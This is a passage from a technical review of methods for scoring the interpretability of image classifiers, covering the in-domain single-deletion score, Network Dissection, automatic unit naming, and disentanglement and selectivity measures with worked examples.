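ROAR also favours smooth maps. In the 2021 CIFAR-10 experiments, smoothing the maps from a method called InputIBA improved its score to about the level of Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurriness in ROAR and in ROAD, a related test that fills in pixels from their surroundings without retraining the network. Networks with coarser final grids produce smoother Grad-CAM maps, so this bias could easily be mistaken for an effect of connectivity.

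A more basic problem for comparing networks is that ROAR never scores the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the results come from a series of retrained models, so they reflect which features matter in the dataset more than which ones the original network uses. Two designs might also differ in how well they learn from damaged pictures, which doesn't show whether their original maps were faithful.

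### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse and colleagues designed a score to deal with unfamiliar images, leaking masks and calibration together. They divide each image into a grid of 4 by 4 patches and delete one patch at a time, restoring it before deleting the next. To delete a patch, they set its normalised pixel values to zero, which is roughly the average colour of the dataset. They then compare the drop in the correct class's logit with the sum of the attribution map inside the patch.

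With $a_{n,m}$ for the attribution sum in patch $m$ of image $n$, $f_t$ for the logit of the correct class, $x_n^{(m)}$ for the image without patch $m$, and $r$ for Spearman's rank correlation over the 16 patches, the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) is

$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big(a_{n,m}\big)_{m=1}^{16},\ \big(f_t(x_n)-f_t(x_n^{(m)})\big)_{m=1}^{16}\Big)$$

The calculation for a single image with only four patches looks like this, with a logit of 10 for the intact image:

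| Patch | Attribution sum | Rank | Logit without the patch | Drop | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 6, so for four patches

$$r = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 6}{4\,(4^2-1)} = 0.4$$

Doubling all the logits would double the drops to 8, 2, 4 and 1 but wouldn't change the ranks or the score. This is why Hesse and colleagues consider the score suitable for comparing different networks. Random maps score about 0 on average. A centre-weighted map probably scores higher on ordinary photographs, so one should compute its score for each network as a baseline.

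The score is "in-domain" because Hesse and colleagues first fine-tune the trained network, meaning that they continue training it, on the kinds of images used in the evaluation. They cover one randomly chosen patch in half of the training images and leave the other half intact. This matches the proportion in the evaluation, which compares an intact image with one that lacks a patch. Because the patch is chosen at random, its position gives no information about the image's class. The same fine-tuned network can be used for every attribution method. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 for 30 passes through the data took about seven hours.

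The fine-tuning had the intended effect. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images went from 76.1% to 76.9%. Hesse and colleagues measured accuracy again after deleting whichever patch did the most damage, and fine-tuning raised it from 41.9% to 54.0%. Fine-tuning also changed which attribution method scored highest. Grad-CAM led with 0.34 before fine-tuning but scored 0.24 afterward, slightly behind the 0.26 of a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from random noise instead of a blank image.

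Those scores are low for a correlation, but BagNet-33, which adds up evidence from small areas of the image and produces its map directly from that sum, scored 0.80. Hesse and colleagues also found higher scores for VGG-16 than for ResNet-50, and lower scores for deeper ResNets. Each score describes a network together with an attribution method. A higher score means that the method's maps better predict the effect of deleting patches. This may make the network easier to explain, but it doesn't show that people understand it better.

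### What the validation covers

Hesse and colleagues checked whether the ranking of attribution methods on ResNet-50 depended on their choices.

| Change | Rank correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Random values instead of zeros as fill-in | 0.99 |
| A blurred image instead of zeros as fill-in | 0.96 |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, five in all | At least 0.996 |
| 4 patches instead of 16 | 0.93 |
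| 64 patches instead of 16 | 0.90 |

This is much more stable than the deletion ranking in Picard and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned the network again for each fill-in, so it had already been trained on images with patches covered that way.

The correlations concern attribution methods, so they don't show that a gap between a plain and a residual network would persist with another fill-in. All five copies also started from the same trained weights, and the seeds varied only the fine-tuning. Comparing connectivity therefore requires several independently trained copies of each design, each fine-tuned separately, and preferably a second fill-in.

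### Patches, combinations and the fine-tuned network

With 16 patches, the score can't distinguish a map that marks a bird's eye from one that marks the leaves beside it in the same patch. Smaller patches give more detail but make the task too hard for current methods, most of which scored between 0 and 0.06 with 64 patches. Larger patches slightly favour coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's.

Deleting one patch at a time also misses redundant evidence. If an image shows two dogs in different patches and either is enough for the prediction, deleting one may barely change the logit. A heatmap that marks both dogs would then score poorly, even though deleting both would change the prediction. Fine-tuning may make this more common, because it trains the network not to depend on any single patch.

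Fine-tuning also changes the network being tested. Hesse and colleagues measured the average difference in the probability given to the correct class, which was 0.049 between the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16, a different architecture. But two matched networks that differ only in a few lateral connections might be more alike than ResNet-50 and VGG-16, in which case fine-tuning could change each network as much as the two differ from each other. Fine-tuning also changed accuracy by different amounts, from a loss of 0.7 points for a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation (a rescaling step between layers) to a gain of 4.2 points for BagNet-33, so networks that matched in accuracy beforehand may need matching again.

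### Use and criticism in 2026

Researchers have started to use the score as a benchmark. *DECAF* (You, 2026) applies it to a new attribution method on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and the transformer ViT-B/16. Its ResNet-50 scores for two versions of Integrated Gradients, 0.194 and 0.252, are almost the same as the published 0.196 and 0.255.

You's results also show how much a method's score depends on whether the test deletes parts of the image in the same way the method does. KernelSHAP, which estimates importance by deleting many random combinations of patches, had the highest average score over the three networks, 0.447 against 0.379 for the best version of DECAF. But when bird parts in the FunnyBirds images were replaced in two ways that neither method had used, KernelSHAP scored 0.299 and DECAF 0.406. A high single-deletion score may therefore not carry over to other ways of altering the image.

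Another of You's tests matters more for comparing networks. It deleted each patch and used the size of the logit change, without its sign, as the map. The score's formula uses the same quantity with its sign, yet the map scored 0.671 on VGG-16, 0.384 on ResNet-50 and 0.058 on ViT-B/16. Deleting a patch must therefore often raise the logit in the last two networks. Hesse and colleagues likewise found that taking absolute values lowered the score of the best Integrated Gradients version from 0.255 to 0.125. Taking absolute values can therefore create a gap between two networks' scores that is unrelated to how faithful the original maps were.

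Zhu and colleagues make the most direct challenge to the score. Their detector separated its altered images from normal ones with a value of 0.80 on ResNet-50, which is better than the 0.90 for deletion and insertion but still far from 0.5. However, they used the original network to judge which images are unfamiliar, whereas Hesse and colleagues claim only that the altered images are familiar to the fine-tuned network. The result supports the concern that the score describes a different network from the original, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuning failed.

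The images in that test may also have lost more than one patch. Zhu and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 10.6 decibels, a measure that falls as an altered image departs from the original. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing only a sixteenth of an image gives a mean squared error of at most 1/16, so the ratio can't fall below

$$10\log_{10}\frac{1}{1/16} \approx 12.0\ \text{decibels}$$

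Unless they scaled the pixels differently, their images were more heavily altered than the 16-patch score requires.

Zhu and colleagues propose filling the gaps with a diffusion model, which turns noise into realistic images step by step. They remove the least important regions first and use the tested network's gradients to keep the diffusion model from adding new evidence for the class. This leaves the original weights unchanged, and the detector's value fell to 0.69. The method takes about four seconds per image and map on ViT-B/16, or roughly 56 hours for the ImageNet validation set. It also brings back earlier problems when comparing two networks, because the fill-in depends on the network and the score again follows the network's confidence. The single-deletion score suits that comparison better, provided one also checks how much fine-tuning has changed each network.

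## Match units to named visual concepts

A faithful heatmap shows which part of a photograph a prediction depends on, but not what the network recognised there. The units involved might respond to fur, dogs or the colour brown. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to find out by comparing each unit's activation maps with labelled images. It needs no attribution method and scores each layer by the number of different concepts its units match.

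### The procedure

The images come from Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues merged from five datasets. It has 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, while most other labels mark exact pixels. For each unit $k$, one then takes these steps:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
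2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of the unit's values exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
4. Compute the IoU between the marked pixels and every concept.
5. Label the unit with its best concept if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

This is the same IoU as for heatmaps, except that it divides the total overlap across all images by the total union. Both totals exclude images that have no label of the same category as the concept. The layer's score is its number of "unique detectors", meaning the number of distinct concepts among its units' labels.

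Suppose there are 1,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels, or ten million pixels in total. The unit then marks about 50,000 of them.

| Concept | Pixels showing it | Of these, marked by the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20/130 = 0.154 |
| Cat | 80,000 | 6,000 | 6/124 = 0.048 |
| Grass | 600,000 | 24,000 | 24/626 = 0.038 |

The unit gets the label "dog" even though it marks more grass than dog, because it misses nearly all the grass. "Cat" also passes the cut-off, but each unit gets only its highest-scoring label.

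Marking pixels at random would give an IoU of at most about 0.005, well below the 0.04 cut-off, because the unit would cover only 0.5% of any concept. Untrained copies of the network give a more realistic baseline, because even random filters can respond to colours and edges. A unit with a modest IoU can still be a useful detector. In later work by some of the same researchers, a unit with an IoU of 0.09 for "airplane" separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

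Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels by showing crowdworkers the image patches that most strongly activated each unit of an AlexNet. Among units that people could interpret, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% of descriptions written by people in the last layer and 82% in the first.

### The rotation experiment

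Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and replaced them with 256 random mixtures of those units. If $f(x)$ holds the original activations at one position, the new ones are $Qf(x)$, where $Q$ is a random rotation. For example, rotating a dog unit and a car unit by 45 degrees would give one unit that responds to both dogs and cars, and another that responds to the difference between the two original activations.

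No information is lost, because the rest of the network, $g$, can undo the rotation first:

$$g(Q^{T}Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The two networks therefore give the same output for every image, but the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations also lowered the number, and larger rotations lowered it more.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) extended the study in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, and the score dropped in both. They also retrained the layers above the rotation. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotated units and 51.9% with the original ones, so a network can learn almost as well from rotated units.

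None of the heatmap scores would reflect this difference. The rotation does not change the gradients with respect to the pixels, the effect of deleting a patch, or the Grad-CAM map of the rotated layer. The Grad-CAM map stays the same because the weights $\alpha$ rotate along with the activations, and $(Q\alpha)^{T}(Qf) = \alpha^{T}f$. Two networks can therefore have identical Grad-CAM maps even if one has five times as many nameable concepts among its units.

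### The 2017 ranking of architectures

In the original study, ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet, which came second. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects.

This ranking is now mainly of historical interest. The networks differ in depth, width and accuracy as well as connectivity, and the order depends on the counting method. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first. VGG-16 has 512 units in its last convolutional layer, while ResNet-152 has 2,048.

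Training choices also affect the number and type of detectors. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but clearly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling in batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its features during training. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, led to more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Training the same AlexNet with three more random seeds gave similar totals, though one would need to repeat this check for each new design.

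### Switching units off

A unit can match a concept that the network does not use. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore switched off individual units in AlexNet and ResNet-18 in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered AlexNet's overall accuracy on 365 kinds of place from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing random mixtures of units lowered accuracy on individual classes less than removing single units did. Removing units with a higher concept IoU tended to lower accuracy more on the most affected class, although a unit's selectivity for a class predicted this drop better.

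Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, combined dissection and removal in a VGG-16 trained on scenes. They ranked the last layer's units by how much removing each one impaired the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The four most important units had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resort against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
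|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the 20 units most important to a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. Units that were important to many classes had higher IoU scores.

Removing a unit can show that it matters, but not that its label is correct. The label gains support only when the affected classes are the ones we would expect from that label. The network's architecture also affects the test. In a residual network, zeroing a unit before the addition leaves the copy carried by the skip connection, so the unit could seem less important than its counterpart in a plain network.

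### How the method's faults bias a comparison

A unit counts as uninterpretable if Broden has no label for what it detects. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of a concept that is hard to name. If lateral connections made units respond to long, smooth contours, those units might add nothing to the score, and the lateral network would look less interpretable than it is. Training both networks on the same images reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

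Combining concepts into formulas such as "(cat or car) and white" extends the vocabulary. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives a six-pixel example in which a unit is active on three pixels and the best single concept has an IoU of 2/4. Requiring a second concept at the same pixels excludes the pixels where the first concept is present but the unit is inactive, which raises the IoU to 2/3. Allowing longer formulas can only raise the best possible score, so two networks being compared need the same maximum length. The search method also matters. The usual shortcut follows only the most promising combinations, and when concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the formulas it found were not the best available.

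Examining only the strongest activations favours sparse networks. The top 0.5% of positions includes half of the active positions for a unit that is active at 1% of positions, but only a hundredth for a unit that is active at 50%. Weaker activations can also matter. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that masking lower ranges of activation changed predictions about as much as masking the highest. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide each unit's activations into ranges and label each range separately.

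A very sparse ReLU unit, active at fewer than 0.5% of positions, has a threshold of zero, so marking every pixel at or above the threshold marks the whole image. Marking only pixels above zero avoids this.

The activation threshold also affects the labels. Zhou and colleagues found that loosening the threshold changed the labels of a horse unit and a painting unit to brown. Bau and colleagues used the top 1% of activations in 2020, so their counts are not directly comparable with those from 2017.

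The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is just as arbitrary, and it excludes large concepts. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can't pass, even if every marked pixel lies on it, because a unit's marked pixels make up only 0.5% of the total and 0.5% divided by 12.5% is 0.04. A design whose units respond to large regions such as sky could therefore lose matches. The cut-off also admits units that respond to many different concepts. If a unit's marked pixels are divided equally among 12 separate concepts, each as large as the marked region, its IoU with each is 1/23, or about 0.043, and it still counts as a detector.

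Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of their networks stayed the same under different cut-offs, but those networks were very different. If two designs are closely matched, a few units scoring just above or below the 0.04 cut-off could determine which design ranks higher. One should therefore report results over a range of cut-offs, as with localisation thresholds.

### Counts or fractions

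A wider layer has more units that could match a concept. When Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and replaced the fully connected layers with average pooling, the number of unique detectors rose considerably. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more. A wider network therefore scores higher on the number of unique detectors at first, but once that number levels off, extra width lowers its score on unique detectors per unit.

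The number of concepts matched and the share of units that match a concept can rank two layers differently. Suppose each unit matches at most one concept. In a plain layer of 512 units, 128 concepts have two matching units each, while in a residual layer of 2,048 units, 200 concepts have four each. The residual layer matches more concepts, but only about 39% of its units match one, compared with 50% in the plain layer.

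| Score | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Unique detectors | 128 | 200 |
| Share of units that match a concept | 50% | 39% |
| Unique detectors per unit | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Unique detectors among 512 randomly chosen units | 128 | About 137 |

The last row is based on equal-sized random samples of units from each layer. If a concept has four units and the sample contains a quarter of the layer, the chance that it includes at least one of the four is about $1 - 0.75^4 = 0.68$, so about 137 of 200 such concepts would remain. By this measure the two layers are nearly equal, although the count favours the residual layer and both fractions favour the plain one.

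The equal-sample count is the fairest single number for comparing variety. The share of matching units is also worth reporting because it measures how much of the layer a person could name. Pruning can raise this share just by removing unmatched units, so the number of matches is needed too.

### Automatic names

Newer methods can name units without hand-drawn masks. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to compare a unit's responses with a list of words. In Describe-and-Dissect, a vision-language model describes the image regions that activate the unit, and a language model summarises the descriptions. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether vision-language models name units in ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 better when they also receive contrasting images.

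*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches for a unit's name over repeated rounds. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The language model is then given the scores so far and proposes a new concept. After ten rounds, it also proposes a more general concept based on the best three, and the unit is named after the highest-scoring concept.

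For one unit, the search started from labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended at "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the final names were not on the initial list of ImageNet classes, so a fixed vocabulary can miss better names even for networks trained on familiar photographs. The search works less well for medical or satellite images if the language model and the generator don't cover the concepts.

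These methods give every unit a name, so the number of named units doesn't measure how interpretable a network is. Comparing networks requires measuring how well the names fit.

### Testing the names

People often check a unit's name by looking at the images that activate the unit most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why this is insufficient, using a unit that responds to pets. The unit is active on images of two dogs and a cat, so the name "animal" would pass the check, but the unit is inactive on images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

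| Proposed name | Share of active images that fit the name | Share of fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a unit responds to pets, checking only the images that activate it can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because both names fit all of those images. The crowdworker check in Network Dissection had this weakness. Checking only images that fit the name has the opposite problem. The name "dog" is too narrow, but it scores as well as "pet" because the unit also responds to dogs.

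Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested 18 measures by randomly removing half of a concept's labels or doubling their number. A sound measure should drop in both cases. Only IoU, the F1 score, cosine similarity, Pearson correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. IoU is therefore a sound measure for Network Dissection to use, even if its thresholds are open to question. On units whose function was known, such as those in the final layer, correlation best separated right names from wrong ones. Unlike IoU, it uses all activations and needs no threshold.

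In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues used correlation to evaluate explanations of 100 units each from a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Crowdworkers marked which images showed the named concept. Choosing the most informative images and using statistics to combine the ratings cut the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720.

The best names came from Linear Explanations, a method that fits concepts to a unit's full range of activations. On ResNet-50, its one-concept names had an average correlation of 0.18 with the units' activations, compared with 0.16 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.12 for MAIA, an agent that can generate and edit images to test hypotheses. At 0.18, the named concept accounts for only about 3% of the variation in a unit's activation. Crowdworkers' labelling errors probably lowered these figures (they mislabelled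 about 13% of images in a trial), but a name that fits a unit's top images can still leave most of its behaviour unexplained.

Another test, the CoSy benchmark, generates images of the named concept and checks whether the unit responds more strongly to them than to other images. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, names from LINE scored 0.97 and those from CLIP-Dissect 0.87, where 1 is perfect. But this test tends to favour names that are too specific, and LINE and CoSy used the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. LINE also had the highest overall correlation in a test without generated images, although Describe-and-Dissect did better on both ResNets trained on places.

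Zaigrajew and colleagues also used an image editor to remove the named object from photographs. Erasing a volcano or a steam train brought the corresponding unit's activation close to zero. This is more direct evidence that a unit's name is right, but the editor sometimes left the object in place or introduced artefacts, so a failed test doesn't prove the name is wrong.

The choice of naming method can affect a comparison between networks as much as the networks themselves do. Before the crowdworker study, Oikarinen and colleagues scored the names automatically, using a vision-language model to judge whether each image matched the name. INVERT, in the table below, chooses names from the dataset's class labels.

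| Naming method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.241 | 0.297 |

ResNet-50's units look easier to name than the transformer's with INVERT, but harder with Linear Explanations. The differences between the two networks are small with the other two methods. Network Dissection scored only 0.124 on ResNet-50, probably because Broden lacks concepts, such as animal species, that are needed to describe units in a network trained on ImageNet.

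A comparison of two connectivities should use at least two naming methods and test the names on images that were not used to choose them. Shuffling the names among the units within each network and recomputing the correlation gives the level expected by chance.

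## Measure whether features are mixed or kept apart

When a unit's name doesn't fully explain its behaviour, the rest may come from unrelated features. Disentanglement scores measure how far separate units represent separate features. A layer can fall short in two ways, either of which can occur without the other. One unit may respond to several unrelated features, such as fish and buses, which makes it *polysemantic*. Or several units may share one feature, so that it can't be detected from any single unit.

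### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

The best-known scores require images whose *factors of variation*, such as shape, colour and position, are known. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, train a simple model, called a probe, to predict each factor from the units. The probe yields an importance matrix, in which $R_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to predicting factor $j$. For a linear probe, this is the size of the unit's weight. With $K$ factors, $L$ units and each column scaled to add up to 1,

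$$P_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}},\qquad D_i = 1+\sum_{j}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij},\qquad C_j = 1+\sum_{i}R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij}$$

*Disentanglement* $D_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ helps predict only one factor and 0 if it helps predict all of them equally. *Completeness* $C_j$ is 1 if a single unit predicts factor $j$ and 0 if all units contribute equally. The third score, *informativeness*, measures how accurately the probe predicts the factors.

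Suppose each image shows one object that is round or square, red or blue, and anywhere from the left edge to the right. Unit A adds 1 to its activation if the object is square and another 1 if it is red. Unit B measures how far the object is to the left of the centre, and unit C how far it is to the right.

| | Shape | Colour | Position | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 |
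| Unit B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unit C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Completeness | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | |

Unit A divides its importance equally between two of the three factors, so its disentanglement is $1-\log_3 2 \approx 0.37$. The overall score weights each unit by its share of the matrix total, while completeness is a plain average:

$$D = \tfrac23(0.37)+\tfrac16(1)+\tfrac16(1)\approx 0.58,\qquad C=\tfrac13(1+1+0.37)\approx 0.79$$

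The probe can recover the position exactly by subtracting B from C. But an activation of 1 in unit A could mean a blue square or a red circle, so the probe explains only half the variation in shape and in colour. Informativeness, measured as the average share of variation explained, is $(0.5+0.5+1)/3\approx 0.67$.

### Two other scores that use factors

*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced the mutual information gap. For each factor $v_j$, one finds the two units that carry the most information about it, $u_{(1)}$ and $u_{(2)}$, and takes the difference:

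$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{I(u_{(1)};v_j)-I(u_{(2)};v_j)}{H(v_j)}$$

In the example, unit A gives half a bit of information about shape and half a bit about colour, and the other units give none, so the gaps for shape and colour are both 0.5. B and C tie on position, so its gap is 0 and the average of the three gaps is 0.33. If two units both detected dogs perfectly, the gap for dogs would also be 0. Layers with hundreds of units often contain such duplicates, which makes this score a poor fit for classifiers.

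The mean correlation coefficient assigns a different unit $\pi(j)$ to each factor and chooses the assignment with the highest average correlation:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\max_{\pi}\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big|\mathrm{corr}(v_j,u_{\pi(j)})\big|$$

Unit A has a correlation of 0.71 with both shape and colour but can be assigned to only one of them. If positions are spread evenly, B and C each have a correlation of 0.89 with position. The remaining factor gets 0, so the average score is 0.53. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) also uses this coefficient without known factors, by matching the units of two copies of a network trained from different seeds. This comparison shows whether the same units recur, but not whether a person could understand them.

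### How these scores can mislead

A low disentanglement score doesn't mean information is missing. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a layer in which every unit mixes all factors equally. The layer's disentanglement is 0, yet a linear probe can recover every factor perfectly.

The opposite error, a score that is too high, matters more for classifiers. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built artificial codes with known properties and found that the disentanglement score could be perfect even after nine of ten factors were lost. A network trained to name shapes doesn't need colour and may discard it, so its disentanglement score should be reported with its informativeness score. Joshi and colleagues also found that when the factors were strongly correlated, the mean correlation coefficient rose as high as 0.97 for codes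 that still mixed them.

Layer width affects completeness because the logarithm's base is the number of units, $L$. A factor split equally between two units has a completeness of 0.37 in a layer of three units, 0.89 in a layer of 512 and 0.91 in a layer of 2,048. The effective number of units per factor, $L^{1-C_j}$, is 2 in all three cases, so it is the better measure to report when widths differ.

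Wide layers also make chance matches more likely. Joshi and colleagues show that for random activations, the mean correlation coefficient grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln L/n}$, where $L$ is the number of units and $n$ is the number of images. With 2,048 units, this is about 0.39 for 100 images and 0.04 for 10,000. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) used 10,000 images to train the probe and 5,000 to test it.

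The disentanglement score also depends on the probe. Eastwood and Williams compared several models that compress images into ten numbers, including a VAE and a β-VAE. With a linear probe, the VAE scored 0.67 and the β-VAE 0.66. With a random forest, which can use nonlinear relationships, the VAE scored 0.86 and the β-VAE 0.90, so their order reversed. Comparing two networks fairly therefore requires the same type of probe for both, tuned equally carefully.

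### Why these scores need rendered images

Photographs rarely come with a list of factors and their values, and many factors vary together, as boats and water do. There is also no single correct list. For example, an object's size in the picture depends on its real size and its distance, so a unit that tracks any of the three could count as well separated. Learning the factors from the photographs doesn't solve the problem, because it requires built-in assumptions about both the models and the data, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

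A renderer can supply the factors and vary them independently. Eastwood and Williams generated 200,000 images of a teapot with random horizontal and vertical viewing angles and random amounts of red, green and blue. Even with independent factors, completeness can be low when the arrangement is sensible. The horizontal angle is circular, and several units together encoded it in patterns resembling sines and cosines.

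One can compare two architectures by training both on the rendered images, ideally to predict all the factors, since a network trained to predict only some may discard the others. One can also test networks trained on photographs, but the rendered images may differ from their training data, and this may affect one architecture more than the other.

### The class selectivity index

Some scores need only class labels. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, average each unit's activation map over all positions and then over all images of each class. With $\mu_{\max}$ for the highest class average and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ for the mean over the other classes,

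$$\mathrm{SI}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A unit that averages 3 on huskies and 1 on other classes has an index of 0.5. The index runs from 0 to 1 for ReLU units, but it can fall outside this range for units with negative values.

The class selectivity index is a weak measure of whether a unit mixes features. In a network with 1,000 classes, a unit that responds equally to 100 unrelated classes and does not respond to the rest scores 0.82 out of a maximum of 1. A unit that detects wheels is easy to name but may score lower, because it responds to many vehicles to different degrees.

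Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether networks need selective units, by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity. They trained 20 copies per setting. Penalising selectivity raised the accuracy of ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet by over 2%. In ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, they could cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network and dataset tested.

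Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units. They searched for the most selective linear combinations and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity there too. Accurate networks can therefore differ greatly in class selectivity, so matching two designs on accuracy doesn't ensure that they are equally selective.

### SemanticLens

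Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, measure mixing without known factors or labels. They collect the images that activate a unit most strongly, crop them to the relevant part, and use a large pretrained model such as CLIP or DINOv2 to turn each crop into a vector. Crops with similar content get similar vectors. They then compute three scores from the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

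*Clarity* is the average similarity between all pairs of a unit's $n$ crops. For *polysemanticity*, an algorithm sorts the crops into two clusters, and the score is 1 minus the similarity between the clusters' summed vectors, $s_1$ and $s_2$. *Redundancy* belongs to a whole layer of $m$ units. With $\vartheta_k$ for the average vector of unit $k$, it is the average similarity between each unit and the unit most like it:

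$$\text{clarity}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(v_i,v_j),\quad \text{polysemanticity}=1-\cos(s_1,s_2),\quad \text{redundancy}=\frac1m\sum_k\max_{j\ne k}\cos(\vartheta_k,\vartheta_j)$$

A unit's top four crops might show two fish and two buses, where the fish crops have identical vectors, the bus crops have identical vectors, and the fish vectors are perpendicular to the bus vectors. Two of the six possible pairs of crops match, so clarity is 1/3, and polysemanticity is 1. If the four crops had nothing in common, polysemanticity would still be 1, but clarity would be 0. Distinguishing a unit with two themes from a unit with none therefore requires both scores.

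Dreyer and colleagues checked the measures with more than 218 crowdworkers, who rated how clear a unit's crops were, counted their themes, or picked the odd one out of three sets of crops. The researchers discarded between 18% and 45% of the submissions, depending on the task, for poor performance on control questions or inconsistent answers. The computed scores correlated with the remaining answers at above 0.74. All the units came from the penultimate layers of ResNets, so the agreement may not extend to plain or dense networks, or to early layers.

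Among networks pretrained on ImageNet, wide networks such as ResNet101 had more redundant units, while the narrow ResNet18 had more polysemantic units. ResNets had clearer units than vision transformers. A ResNet50 with a longer training recipe also had clearer units than the standard ResNet50, so architecture is only one possible cause of such differences.

In smaller experiments, the same researchers trained four networks on 26 ImageNet classes with and without dropout. The results show how much training matters. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100, and "BN" stands for batch normalisation.

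| Network | Clarity, no dropout | Clarity, dropout | Polysemanticity, no dropout | Polysemanticity, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 91.9 | 92.3 |
| ResNet50 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 | 47.1 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| VGG-13 with BN | 35.5 | 39.6 | 84.7 | 78.4 |

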